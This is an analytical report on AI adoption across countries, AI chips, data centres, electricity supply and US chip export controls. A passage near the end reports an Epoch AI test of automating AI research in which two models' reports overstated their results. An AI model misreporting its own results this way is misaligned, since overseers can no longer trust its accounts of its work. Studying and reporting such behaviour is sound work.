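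Subsidies can make a factory cheaper, but cost may not be the main obstacle. The National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (1992) found that chip makers chose sites more for skilled workers and access to markets than for cheap inputs, except for labour-intensive assembly. Arizona's shortage of technicians and Ohio's shortage of customers suggest this is still true.

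## Statistics on how widely countries use electricity, computers and AI

A technology can reach a country early and still play only a small part in its economy. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measured arrival and use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. It found that newer technologies reached poor countries much sooner than older ones had, but rich countries' lead in using them widened.

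### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

For each country and technology, Comin and Mestieri fitted a curve to the growth of use over time. Leaving out some terms for wages and general trends, it is

ln(use) = ln(national income) + common trend + I + k × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag, the number of years before the country starts using the technology. I is the intensity of use, adjusted for the country's income, and k is a constant for each technology. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and a higher intensity moves it up.

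A late start with a technology matters less as time passes, but a difference in how intensively countries use it does not fade in this way. Suppose one country starts using a technology ten years after its invention and another starts after twenty. Thirty years after the invention, the first country has twice as many years of experience as the second. After 110 years, it has only 11 per cent more.

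| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Lag for early and late adopters (10th and 90th percentiles) | Intensity in the average country (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 12 and 114 | 72 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 and 71 | 48 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 and 17 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 and 9 | 47 |

Early and late adopters got electricity 55 years apart, but personal computers only six years apart. It is less clear that the gap in how intensively countries use technologies has widened. By Comin and Mestieri's trend line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at 55 per cent of the Western intensity, and extending the line gives 24 per cent for one invented in 1983. But the line explains only about a tenth of the variation, and their table shows no obvious trend after railways. They mention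 that the gap may instead have opened around 1860 and then stayed much the same, though they find that a steady decline in relative non-Western use fits better.

When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three quarters of the increase in the income gap between Western countries and the rest from 1820 to 2000. Differences in when technologies arrived mattered most in the nineteenth century, and differences in how intensively countries used them mattered most in the twentieth. In an earlier paper on 15 technologies, they found that intensity of use accounted for around 40 per cent of the variation in income per head.

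These results fit Jeffrey Ding's theory better than they fit the idea that countries lead by getting a technology first. They are less useful for judging the role of building capacity, because intensity of use, like electricity per head, reflects both building and diffusion, and the study does not try to separate the two. Comin and Mestieri also compare countries with the Western average, so their results cannot explain why one Western country overtook another.

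### Ding's comparison of computing skills and computer use

Ding's own statistical test is more relevant to leadership because it concentrates on countries that could plausibly compete for it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he compares software-engineering education with the spread of computers in 19 advanced and emerging economies over about three decades. Countries with stronger software-engineering education tended to computerise more, as his theory predicts.

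Nineteen countries is a small sample, and following each for decades adds less information than it seems to, because a country's universities change slowly. Computer use may also lead countries to teach software engineering, since those that already use many computers have more reason to teach it. The test covers only one step of Ding's argument, from skills to diffusion. He relies on his historical cases for the next step, from diffusion to national leadership.

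### Who used AI in 2026

Chatbots became available in most countries within months, since anyone with an internet connection could open one unless the company running it or the government blocked access. Countries therefore differ mainly in how much people use them.

Microsoft, which sells AI services, publishes the broadest comparison of AI use across countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The figures for early 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026), which summarized Microsoft's latest results.

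| Country | First half of 2025 (%) | April to June 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 41.7 | 49.9 |
| France | 40.9 | 49.6 |
| Norway | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 33.0 |
| Germany | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 23.7 | 31.4 |
| World | 15.1 | 18.8 |

The United States ranked 21st out of 147 economies but had roughly 70 million users, about ten times as many as the United Arab Emirates, which has a population of about 11 million.

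A high share may have as much to do with who lives in a place as with national policy. Fortune (2026) reports that Williamsburg, Virginia, has the highest share of any American county, at 73.7 per cent. Williamsburg is a college town with about the same share as the United Arab Emirates, but it does not lead the United States in technology.

### Why the figures disagree

Microsoft estimates AI use by adjusting anonymised data from its own platforms for each country's devices, internet access and population. A person who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that the measure also leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs. Coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is poor.

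Microsoft has probably missed a great many people in China who use Chinese apps on their phones. China was not among Microsoft's top 30 countries for AI use at the end of 2025, so Microsoft must have put its share of users below 26.5 per cent, or fewer than about 260 million people. China's official internet statistics agency, CNNIC, counted 602 million users of generative AI that December, 42.8 per cent of the whole population. Microsoft also estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the Chinese market, although ByteDance's Doubao had overtaken it in monthly users by then. CNNIC's figure may be too high, but if it is roughly right, a larger share of people used AI in China than in the United States, where Microsoft's estimate was 28.3 per cent.

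Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures the volume of use instead of the number of users. It divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. In its September 2025 figures, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States, in sixth place, 3.6. Claude is popular with programmers, so these figures favour countries with many of them. They exclude China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic instead.

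Americans also do well on a measure closer to actual production. Daniotti (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a model to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. In late 2024, AI helped write nearly 30 per cent of new American functions (small units of a program), compared with a little over 20 per cent in France and Germany and about 12 per cent in China. France is behind the United States on this measure, though far ahead of it on Microsoft's. The study covers only code in one language on the website GitHub, and Chinese programmers also use domestic alternatives. Experienced programmers made nearly all the productivity gains, which partly supports Ding's emphasis on skills.

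Practical advice was the largest category of ChatGPT requests in OpenAI's October 2026 figures, at 28.1 per cent, while coding made up only 4.6 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Help with a recipe or a sore knee may be valuable, but little of that value appears in national output.

Counting the people who use AI will also become less informative as AI agents do more work by themselves, because a country could get far more work out of AI without gaining users. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the monthly number of code changes linked to AI agents on GitHub rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

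### What surveys of firms find

Official surveys collect answers directly from businesses, so they are better evidence on production, but their questions differ. For two years the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Just under 10 per cent said yes in the autumn of 2025. The Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, and the share rose to around 17 or 18 per cent within weeks, so almost all of the increase must have come from the change in wording.

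The European Union's statistics office, Eurostat, found that 20 per cent of firms used at least one type of AI in 2025. Eurostat counts older techniques such as image recognition and leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less. The American survey includes small firms, so the two figures do not show that European firms are ahead. Comparisons within Europe are more reliable because every country asks much the same questions. The share was 42 per cent in Denmark and 5.2 per cent in Romania.

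In Singapore, 62.5 per cent of large firms used AI in 2024, but only 14.5 per cent of small and medium-sized ones did. The figure for smaller firms is surprisingly low, given that more than half of the country's working-age people were using AI by early 2025. Many employees probably use chatbots without telling their employer, and others use them only at home. The high figures for the Gulf states also measure use by individuals, so they may overstate how widely firms there use AI.

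None of these surveys measures intensity in Comin and Mestieri's sense. A firm that tried AI for one advertisement and a firm that has reorganised its whole office around it both answer yes. A survey asking factory owners in 1905 whether they had an electric motor would have had the same problem.

### Do the biggest builders use AI the most?

The United States has by far the most data centres and trains most of the leading models, yet a larger share of people use AI in 20 other economies. Microsoft concludes that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption. That seems right, at least when adoption is measured by the share of people who use AI.

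Infrastructure may still matter, because the mismatch between building data centres and using AI is less striking when countries are compared by data centres per person instead of by their total number. Ireland and Singapore train few frontier models, but both have many data centres for their size, and in Ireland data centres use about a fifth of the country's electricity. However, Ireland's data centres serve customers all over Europe, so it is doubtful that they explain why Irish people use chatbots.

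A country can use AI without building much of it, mainly because people can access it remotely. Factories had to get early electric power from nearby, but a chatbot's answer is a small amount of text that can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates* reports Microsoft's view that a country can adopt AI quickly without its own frontier models or data centres, provided it has good digital infrastructure and policy.

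The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 to 40.6 per cent within about a year. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's free model had scored 16, its successor GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. American researchers had improved the product, and Koreans could use it immediately without building anything in Korea. But better models may not be the only reason use rose. The government was also promoting AI in schools and public services, and a craze for turning photographs into cartoons had brought in millions of new users.

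Microsoft attributes the Emirates' lead to the government, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and used AI in public services early. It also notes that about 67 per cent of people there trust AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. This explanation is harder to test, because using AI could also make people trust it more.

Access through the cloud lasts only as long as a foreign company is willing and allowed to provide it. DeepSeek's market share is highest in countries where American services face restrictions, including China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia.

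### Where poor connections and high prices limit use

Infrastructure matters much more in poorer countries. Microsoft compares the richer "Global North" with the poorer "Global South" for the first quarter of 2026.

| | Global North (%) | Global South (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| Uses the internet | 90.1 | 65.7 |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 |
| Uses AI | 27.5 | 15.4 |

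People in the North were 1.8 times as likely to use AI. Dividing each rate by the share of people who are online cuts the ratio to about 1.3, which suggests that internet access accounts for roughly half of the difference. This estimate is rough because Microsoft already adjusts its AI use figures for internet access, so some of the link between internet access and AI use comes from the method. Many African countries also have the same value because Microsoft gives them their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

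The gap in AI use between North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the gap was roughly stable over this short period when measured as a ratio, the way Comin and Mestieri measured intensity.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connections, data, skills and management among the obstacles in poorer countries. It recommends cheap AI tools for particular tasks in local languages instead of frontier models. Price is also an obstacle, since a $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year and most people in the part of Kenya where Lee and colleagues ran their electricity trial earned less than $1,000. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Microsoft estimates that it is two to four times as popular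 in Africa as elsewhere. Huawei and other Chinese companies also promote it there, so price may not be the only reason for its popularity.

A shortage of local compute probably matters less to people who just want to use a chatbot than to a hospital that isn't allowed to send its records abroad, or a university that wants to train a model in a language foreign companies neglect. If chips became very scarce, suppliers might also serve customers at home first, which would hurt countries that rely on foreign data centres.

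### China's AI+ programme

China's government has made the spread of AI an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set targets of more than 70 per cent penetration of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council expects China to be an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

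The plan does not define the "penetration" that these percentages measure. If every new phone comes with an AI assistant, China could reach 70 per cent without any factory changing how it works. A later plan for manufacturing sets more concrete targets for 2027, including 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 model applications, but China could still meet them with demonstration projects that few other firms copy.

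Chinese consumers have taken up AI quickly. CNNIC's count of users rose from 249 million to 602 million during 2025. Officials report that China's models processed over 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by June 2025, about 300 times as many as at the start of 2024. The increase in tokens overstates the growth in useful work, because newer models use many more tokens for each task.

The evidence on firms is more limited. China's industry ministry says that over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers use AI, but this does not show how much they use it or whether it has made them more productive. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding expected China to have trouble spreading AI because its firms had been slow to adopt earlier information technology and the country lacked skilled workers. The low share of AI-written code in late 2024 fits his view, but that figure predates both the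 plan and the surge in users.

Dan Wang is more optimistic about China's efforts to integrate AI, and the growth in users partly supports his view. Repeated surveys of which tasks ordinary Chinese firms do with AI, and how many hours it saves them, would be a much better test than the official targets.

### American productivity so far

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth is close to the average since 1947, faster than the 1.5 per cent a year of 2007 to 2019, and slower than the nearly 3 per cent a year of 1995 to 2005, when American firms were putting computers and the internet to use. It was also at the low end of the range for the past two years, so growth is not obviously accelerating.

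A technology can be useful for years before it has much effect on productivity growth. If a third of workers use AI and it saves each of them 5 per cent of their time, output per hour rises by about 1.7 per cent in total. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT came out, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

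There is also some doubt about what the 2.1 per cent measures. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment, so heavy investment could raise it even if AI had no effect. But staff who spend months reorganising their work around AI are producing something valuable that the statistics mostly leave out. This would make productivity look too low at first, as may have happened when factories were preparing to use electric motors.

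An ordinary growth rate in 2026 is consistent with both Ding's forecast for AI and the view that AI has little economic value. Electricity took so long to raise productivity that four years of chatbots are too few to tell which view is right, although AI has spread much faster than electric motors did. One country's figures also cannot show which country leads. To find out, economists would need comparable figures for China and Europe, and would have to check whether productivity has risen most in the industries that use AI most.

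## Measurements of chips, data centres and electricity for AI

China leads the United States by a wide margin in electricity, but the United States has an even wider lead in the chips that run AI. In the table, an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. IT power is the electricity available to a data centre's computers, excluding cooling.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
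|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated (trillion kWh) | 2025 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| New generating capacity (GW) | 2024 | 51 | 429 |
| Share of the world's new AI computing power | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Output of the main chip designer (million H100-equivalents) | 2026, estimate | 23 (Nvidia) | 0.88 (Huawei) |
| IT power of one of the largest sites (MW) | Autumn 2026 | 1,037 | 221 |
| Planned spending by large technology firms ($ billion) | 2026 | 670 | 70 |

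The spending figures are the least comparable. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American total at about 2 per cent of national output, but some of that money goes to sites abroad. The Chinese figure is a Goldman Sachs projection for the top internet firms, reported second-hand in *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. The projection presumably leaves out spending by state telecom companies and local governments, so the true gap is probably less than tenfold.

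American firms are also straining their finances to spend this much. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware, the five biggest spenders are on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026.

### Electricity output and new capacity

China produces about a third of the world's electricity, but it generates only about 7,500 kilowatt-hours per person a year, compared with about 13,000 in the United States. China's advantage for AI is how fast it adds generating capacity. Yew and Wen report that its plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for another 1,500 gigawatts. That is more than the capacity of all the power stations in the United States, which OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts at 1,251 gigawatts.

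Capacity figures somewhat overstate China's growth in electricity supply, because two thirds of the planned growth is to come from renewable sources, and a solar farm typically produces 15 to 25 per cent of what it would at full power around the clock. The usual American comparison also contains a small error. Lehane (2025), a letter from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer to the White House science office and the source of the table's 2024 figures, says that China accounted for more than half of the world's growth and the United States for 12 per cent. But the 51 gigawatts the United States added is 12 per cent of China's 429, not of the world total. If China added more than half of the world's new capacity, the American share was between 6 and 11 per cent.

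Estimates vary of how much power American data centres need. Liu (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites a count of more than 3,000 data centres in operation, rated at 49.2 gigawatts, with another 69.6 gigawatts under construction and 276.3 planned. Developers often propose more sites than they intend to build, so the planned figure is a poor forecast. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects data centres to use up to 11.8 per cent of American electricity by 2030, compared with about 4.4 per cent in 2023.

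### Who has the chips

Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. The shares in the table come from its *Geopolitics of AI*, and the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips by how China got them:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 |
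| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, is about an eighth of the world's compute. Without the remote chips, China has about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the share. ChinaTalk took several of its inputs from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

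Chinese figures provide a more independent check. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has 277 exaflops of AI compute, roughly 17 per cent of the national total, which implies about 1,600 exaflops nationally. An H100 delivers about a thousandth of an exaflop at the precision normally used for such totals, so China would have the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s. Counts based on known sites are less reliable, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

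Current production is even more lopsided than the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's total compute output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped chips for Google equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than twice the compute Huawei will produce all year.

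The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI finds that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Usable capacity can grow faster than raw computing power. In one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power rose 2.6-fold.

### The largest sites

Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power of any AI data centre in November, about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About a fifth of these data centre estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft is building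 a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Power is a rough guide to a site's compute. Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but more compute, because its chips do more computation per watt. The difference in compute per watt is larger for Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power and 7 per cent of its compute. A bigger site in the same region, possibly for ByteDance, has 221 megawatts and could reach 700 in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

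### What a gigawatt costs to run

One gigawatt running all year uses

1 million kW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kWh

which costs about $526 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling adds perhaps a fifth to the bill at an efficient site.

The chips cost far more. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a gigawatt can run 500,000 of them, which would cost about $20 billion. The 2 kilowatts and a five-year working life are the author's assumptions. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle, including buildings and chips, at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts.

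| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Electricity at 6 cents | 0.53 |
| Electricity at 12 cents | 1.05 |
| Chips alone, spread over five years | 4.0 |
| Whole site including chips, spread over five years | 6.4 |

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost of the site and its power by about 8 per cent, and free electricity would lower it by about the same amount. This seriously weakens the strongest version of the claim that electricity decides the contest. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, an opinion piece for the South China Morning Post, Xie (2026) argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so the winner will be whoever sells AI services most cheaply, and that electricity drives the price. He may be right about the models, but cheap electricity can't make AI services much cheaper while chips account for most of the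 cost.

### Why speed matters more than price

The Compute Coalition models a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. An American one is worth about $10 billion. A year's delay in starting reduces its value by about $550 million, while doubling electricity prices for the whole twelve years reduces it by $441 million. Companies should therefore be willing to pay double for power if they can get it a year sooner.

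According to Liu, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre loses about $10 billion of revenue for every quarter it is late. The estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a three-month delay is much lower, at about $1.8 billion when scaled up to a gigawatt. They count lost value, which is smaller than lost revenue because the owner still has expenses and receives much of the revenue later. Huang's company sells the chips that go into these buildings, so he benefits when customers hurry.

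In the model, it takes an estimated 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. OpenAI opened the first part of its Abilene site in 13 months. The model doesn't include China, but buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation. The two measures start at different points, and Huawei may have been waiting for chips. Still, these figures give little sign that China completes AI data centres faster than the United States, though it certainly builds power stations faster.

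### When power can make up for worse chips

The compute that a country can run is

compute = c × min(N, P / w)

where N is the number of chips, c is the compute of each, P is the power available and w is the power each chip needs. Chips and power are therefore strict complements.

A country with plenty of power can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. Huawei does this with a system that links 384 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Matching Colossus 2 with the kind of chips used at Horinger would take about 2.4 gigawatts instead of 0.95. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $780 million a year, which a project of that size can afford. China's five-year plan implies adding 2.4 gigawatts of capacity every three days.

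It would also take about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of chips. Huawei will produce only 880,000 in the whole of 2026, and more electricity can't make up the shortfall. DeepSeek has the same problem on a smaller scale. TechNode (2026) reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. By Epoch AI's estimates, 160,000 is about half of the 950DTs Huawei will produce this year.

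Efficient chips can also make up for scarce power, which helps the United States. Colossus 2 has more than twice as much compute per megawatt as Horinger. If American sites received 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output and ran those chips as efficiently as Colossus 2, they would need roughly 14 gigawatts of extra IT power this year. That is well below the 51 gigawatts of generating capacity the country added in 2024, though much of that capacity is solar and much is far from any data centre.

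### The "electron gap"

OpenAI calls the difference between Chinese and American growth in power supply the "electron gap". In his letter, Lehane asks the US government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about twice the amount added in 2024. He argues that China treats generating capacity as the foundation of industrial competitiveness. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Congress in 2025 that the United States needed energy "in all forms". Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply.

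OpenAI has much to gain from being believed. When it sent the letter, it was planning nearly 7 gigawatts of data centres at six sites, costing over $400 billion. It asked for tax credits for AI servers and data centres, loans for grid equipment, and faster environmental permits. Musk needs power for his own sites, and Schmidt is a technology investor. Chinese state media have a different interest in the story, because it implies that American restrictions on chips will fail. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), in the Global Times, calls electricity "Washington's shortest stave", the short plank that limits how much a barrel can hold.

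But people who don't sell data centres also think power is holding the United States back. Rhodium Group calls energy supply and transmission the core constraint on AI data centres outside China, and *The Compute Coalition* reaches much the same conclusion from its own model.

OpenAI's argument is weakest where it infers that an electricity bottleneck would end the US lead in AI. China added eight times as much power capacity as the United States in 2024, yet the United States has kept most of the world's AI compute. The electron gap could decide who leads if China had enough chips to use its power, but Epoch AI doesn't expect that soon. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. OpenAI's argument therefore works better as a warning about the 2030s, or about a sudden improvement in China's chip supply.

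### Idle data centres in China

China has had empty data centres and a shortage of AI compute at the same time. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build, often in remote places with cheap power, and many of the centres did not suit what AI companies wanted to run.

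The estimate of 80 per cent idle is now old, and the use of AI in China has grown enormously since. Epoch AI cites a rack occupancy of about 76 per cent for the area around Horinger, which suggests much less idle capacity, although an occupied rack may still hold a chip that is little used.

The central government still worries about waste. Trivium China notes that it has repeatedly warned local officials against building too many low-quality data centres, yet Inner Mongolia alone plans to expand its computing infrastructure more than tenfold. Projects already operating account for only 7.46 per cent of the planned investment. Local officials who can get land and power but no good chips may still be tempted to build, so the number of data centres may be a poor measure of computing capacity, just as miles of track were a poor measure of what India gained from its railways.

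China has some large, domestically made systems in use. The Global Times visited one in Zhengzhou with 100,000 chips and reported that it could meet 5 to 10 per cent of the country's demand for AI output if used only for that. If so, 10 to 20 such clusters could meet all current demand from Chinese users. The chip shortage may therefore hurt China more in developing frontier models than in serving ordinary users.

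### Grid queues, transformers and jet engines

An American developer who wants to connect a large data centre usually has to wait for the utility or grid operator to study whether existing lines can carry the load. New power stations wait in a separate queue. If the study finds that the grid needs a new line or substation, the project waits for that too. Lehane writes that one transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete and that the wait for critical equipment often exceeds two years. Yew and Wen report that waiting times for grid components have doubled in three years. Transformers are a particular problem because the United States imports many of them.

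Texas shortens the wait for new power stations by letting them connect before all the grid upgrades are finished, as long as they cut their output when the lines are full. OpenAI wants similar rules for data centres that can reduce their consumption at busy times. This would make fuller use of the existing grid without building anything, much as Insull did in Chicago by finding customers who used power at different hours.

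Companies are also generating their own power with gas turbines and fuel cells. Some are converting engines from retired aircraft into generators, and Musk's xAI has installed eight of these in Mississippi. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy told Xinhua that the priority is getting power quickly, regardless of cost or efficiency. This makes commercial sense because electricity is a small share of total costs, but it exposes people living nearby to exhaust fumes.

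In a widely quoted forecast, Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to be 70 gigawatts short, or 33 short after counting on-site generation. The 97 gigawatts must be mainly new demand, because a shortfall of 70 would otherwise leave data centres with less power than they already have. If the gap were not filled, companies would build later or elsewhere.

### Local opposition

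On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

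A developer who loses a vote in one town can often go to the next, so 40 defeats need not slow the country's construction much. They would matter more if states also restricted construction. The American average of 24 months depends largely on places with favourable rules, such as Texas. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) reports that the election of a Democratic governor in Texas has made the rules for new projects there less certain. A one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries in the Carnegie model, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

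State decisions can already stop a project. Regulators in New Mexico blocked permits for a gas pipeline to a large data centre, and in September Oracle warned the developer that it would delay payments if the site did not open on time in 2028. In this respect the United States increasingly resembles London before the national grid. But London's companies could not easily supply the city from elsewhere, whereas a data centre in Ohio or Finland can serve customers in New Mexico.

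### Whether compute turns building into invention

Railways and power lines helped people invent things only indirectly. AI might be different, because data centres that serve customers can also run AI systems that do research. If a country could turn electricity and chips into new ideas, its capacity to build infrastructure would start to merge with its capacity to innovate, and Ding's historical cases would be a poor guide to AI.

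For years, AI researchers have needed compute to test their ideas. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly that year between research and serving users. Half of that total is about as much as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. AI systems can now also do some of the researchers' own work. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. In August 2026, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

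A simple formula shows why this could make compute more valuable. Suppose that a share s of a research project's time goes on running experiments and the rest on people's work. If AI makes the people's work k times faster, and extra chips make the experiments m times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (s/m + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose, for illustration, that s is one half. Doubling the chips alone speeds up research by a third. AI that makes the rest of the work ten times faster speeds it up by 82 per cent. Doubling the chips after that speeds it up by a further 83 per cent, because experiments by then take up most of the time. The more of the work AI can do, the more an extra data centre speeds up research.

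In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the laboratory attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

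However, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a lot of the work just to keep progress on its usual path. But the earlier statement deserves more weight for now, because the October report supported it with numbers and a company chief has an incentive to promote his products.

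Epoch AI tested research ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by having two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one to which they had not been exposed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. The test covered one task, and the models have since improved, so it is weak evidence about next year, but it suggests that in October a company could not get good research ideas simply by running more chips.

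If compute became a good substitute for researchers, the countries with the most chips would gain the most, and China would still be short of chips despite its power stations. Chinese firms could rent some of the compute they lack, since over a third of what they use is already abroad. One sign of the change would be American models pulling steadily further ahead of Chinese ones. In October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

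## What chip export controls have done since 2022

China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit its access to them. The policy rests on the assumption that chips are the scarce input in AI, so a country without them can do little in AI with its power stations and engineers. The controls succeed only if the United States and its allies can withhold the ability to make these chips for longer than China needs to develop it.

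If the bet is sound, several predictions follow:

- China's stock of AI compute should grow more slowly than it would have done under free trade, however many power stations it builds.
- Chinese-made chips should stay years behind, because their makers lack the best machines and memory.
- Chinese AI models should trail American ones by a steady or growing margin.
- Chinese firms should buy American chips in large numbers whenever the rules loosen.

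Critics of the controls expect Chinese chip makers to grow quickly on orders that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, and Chinese developers to learn to get more out of less computing power.

### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

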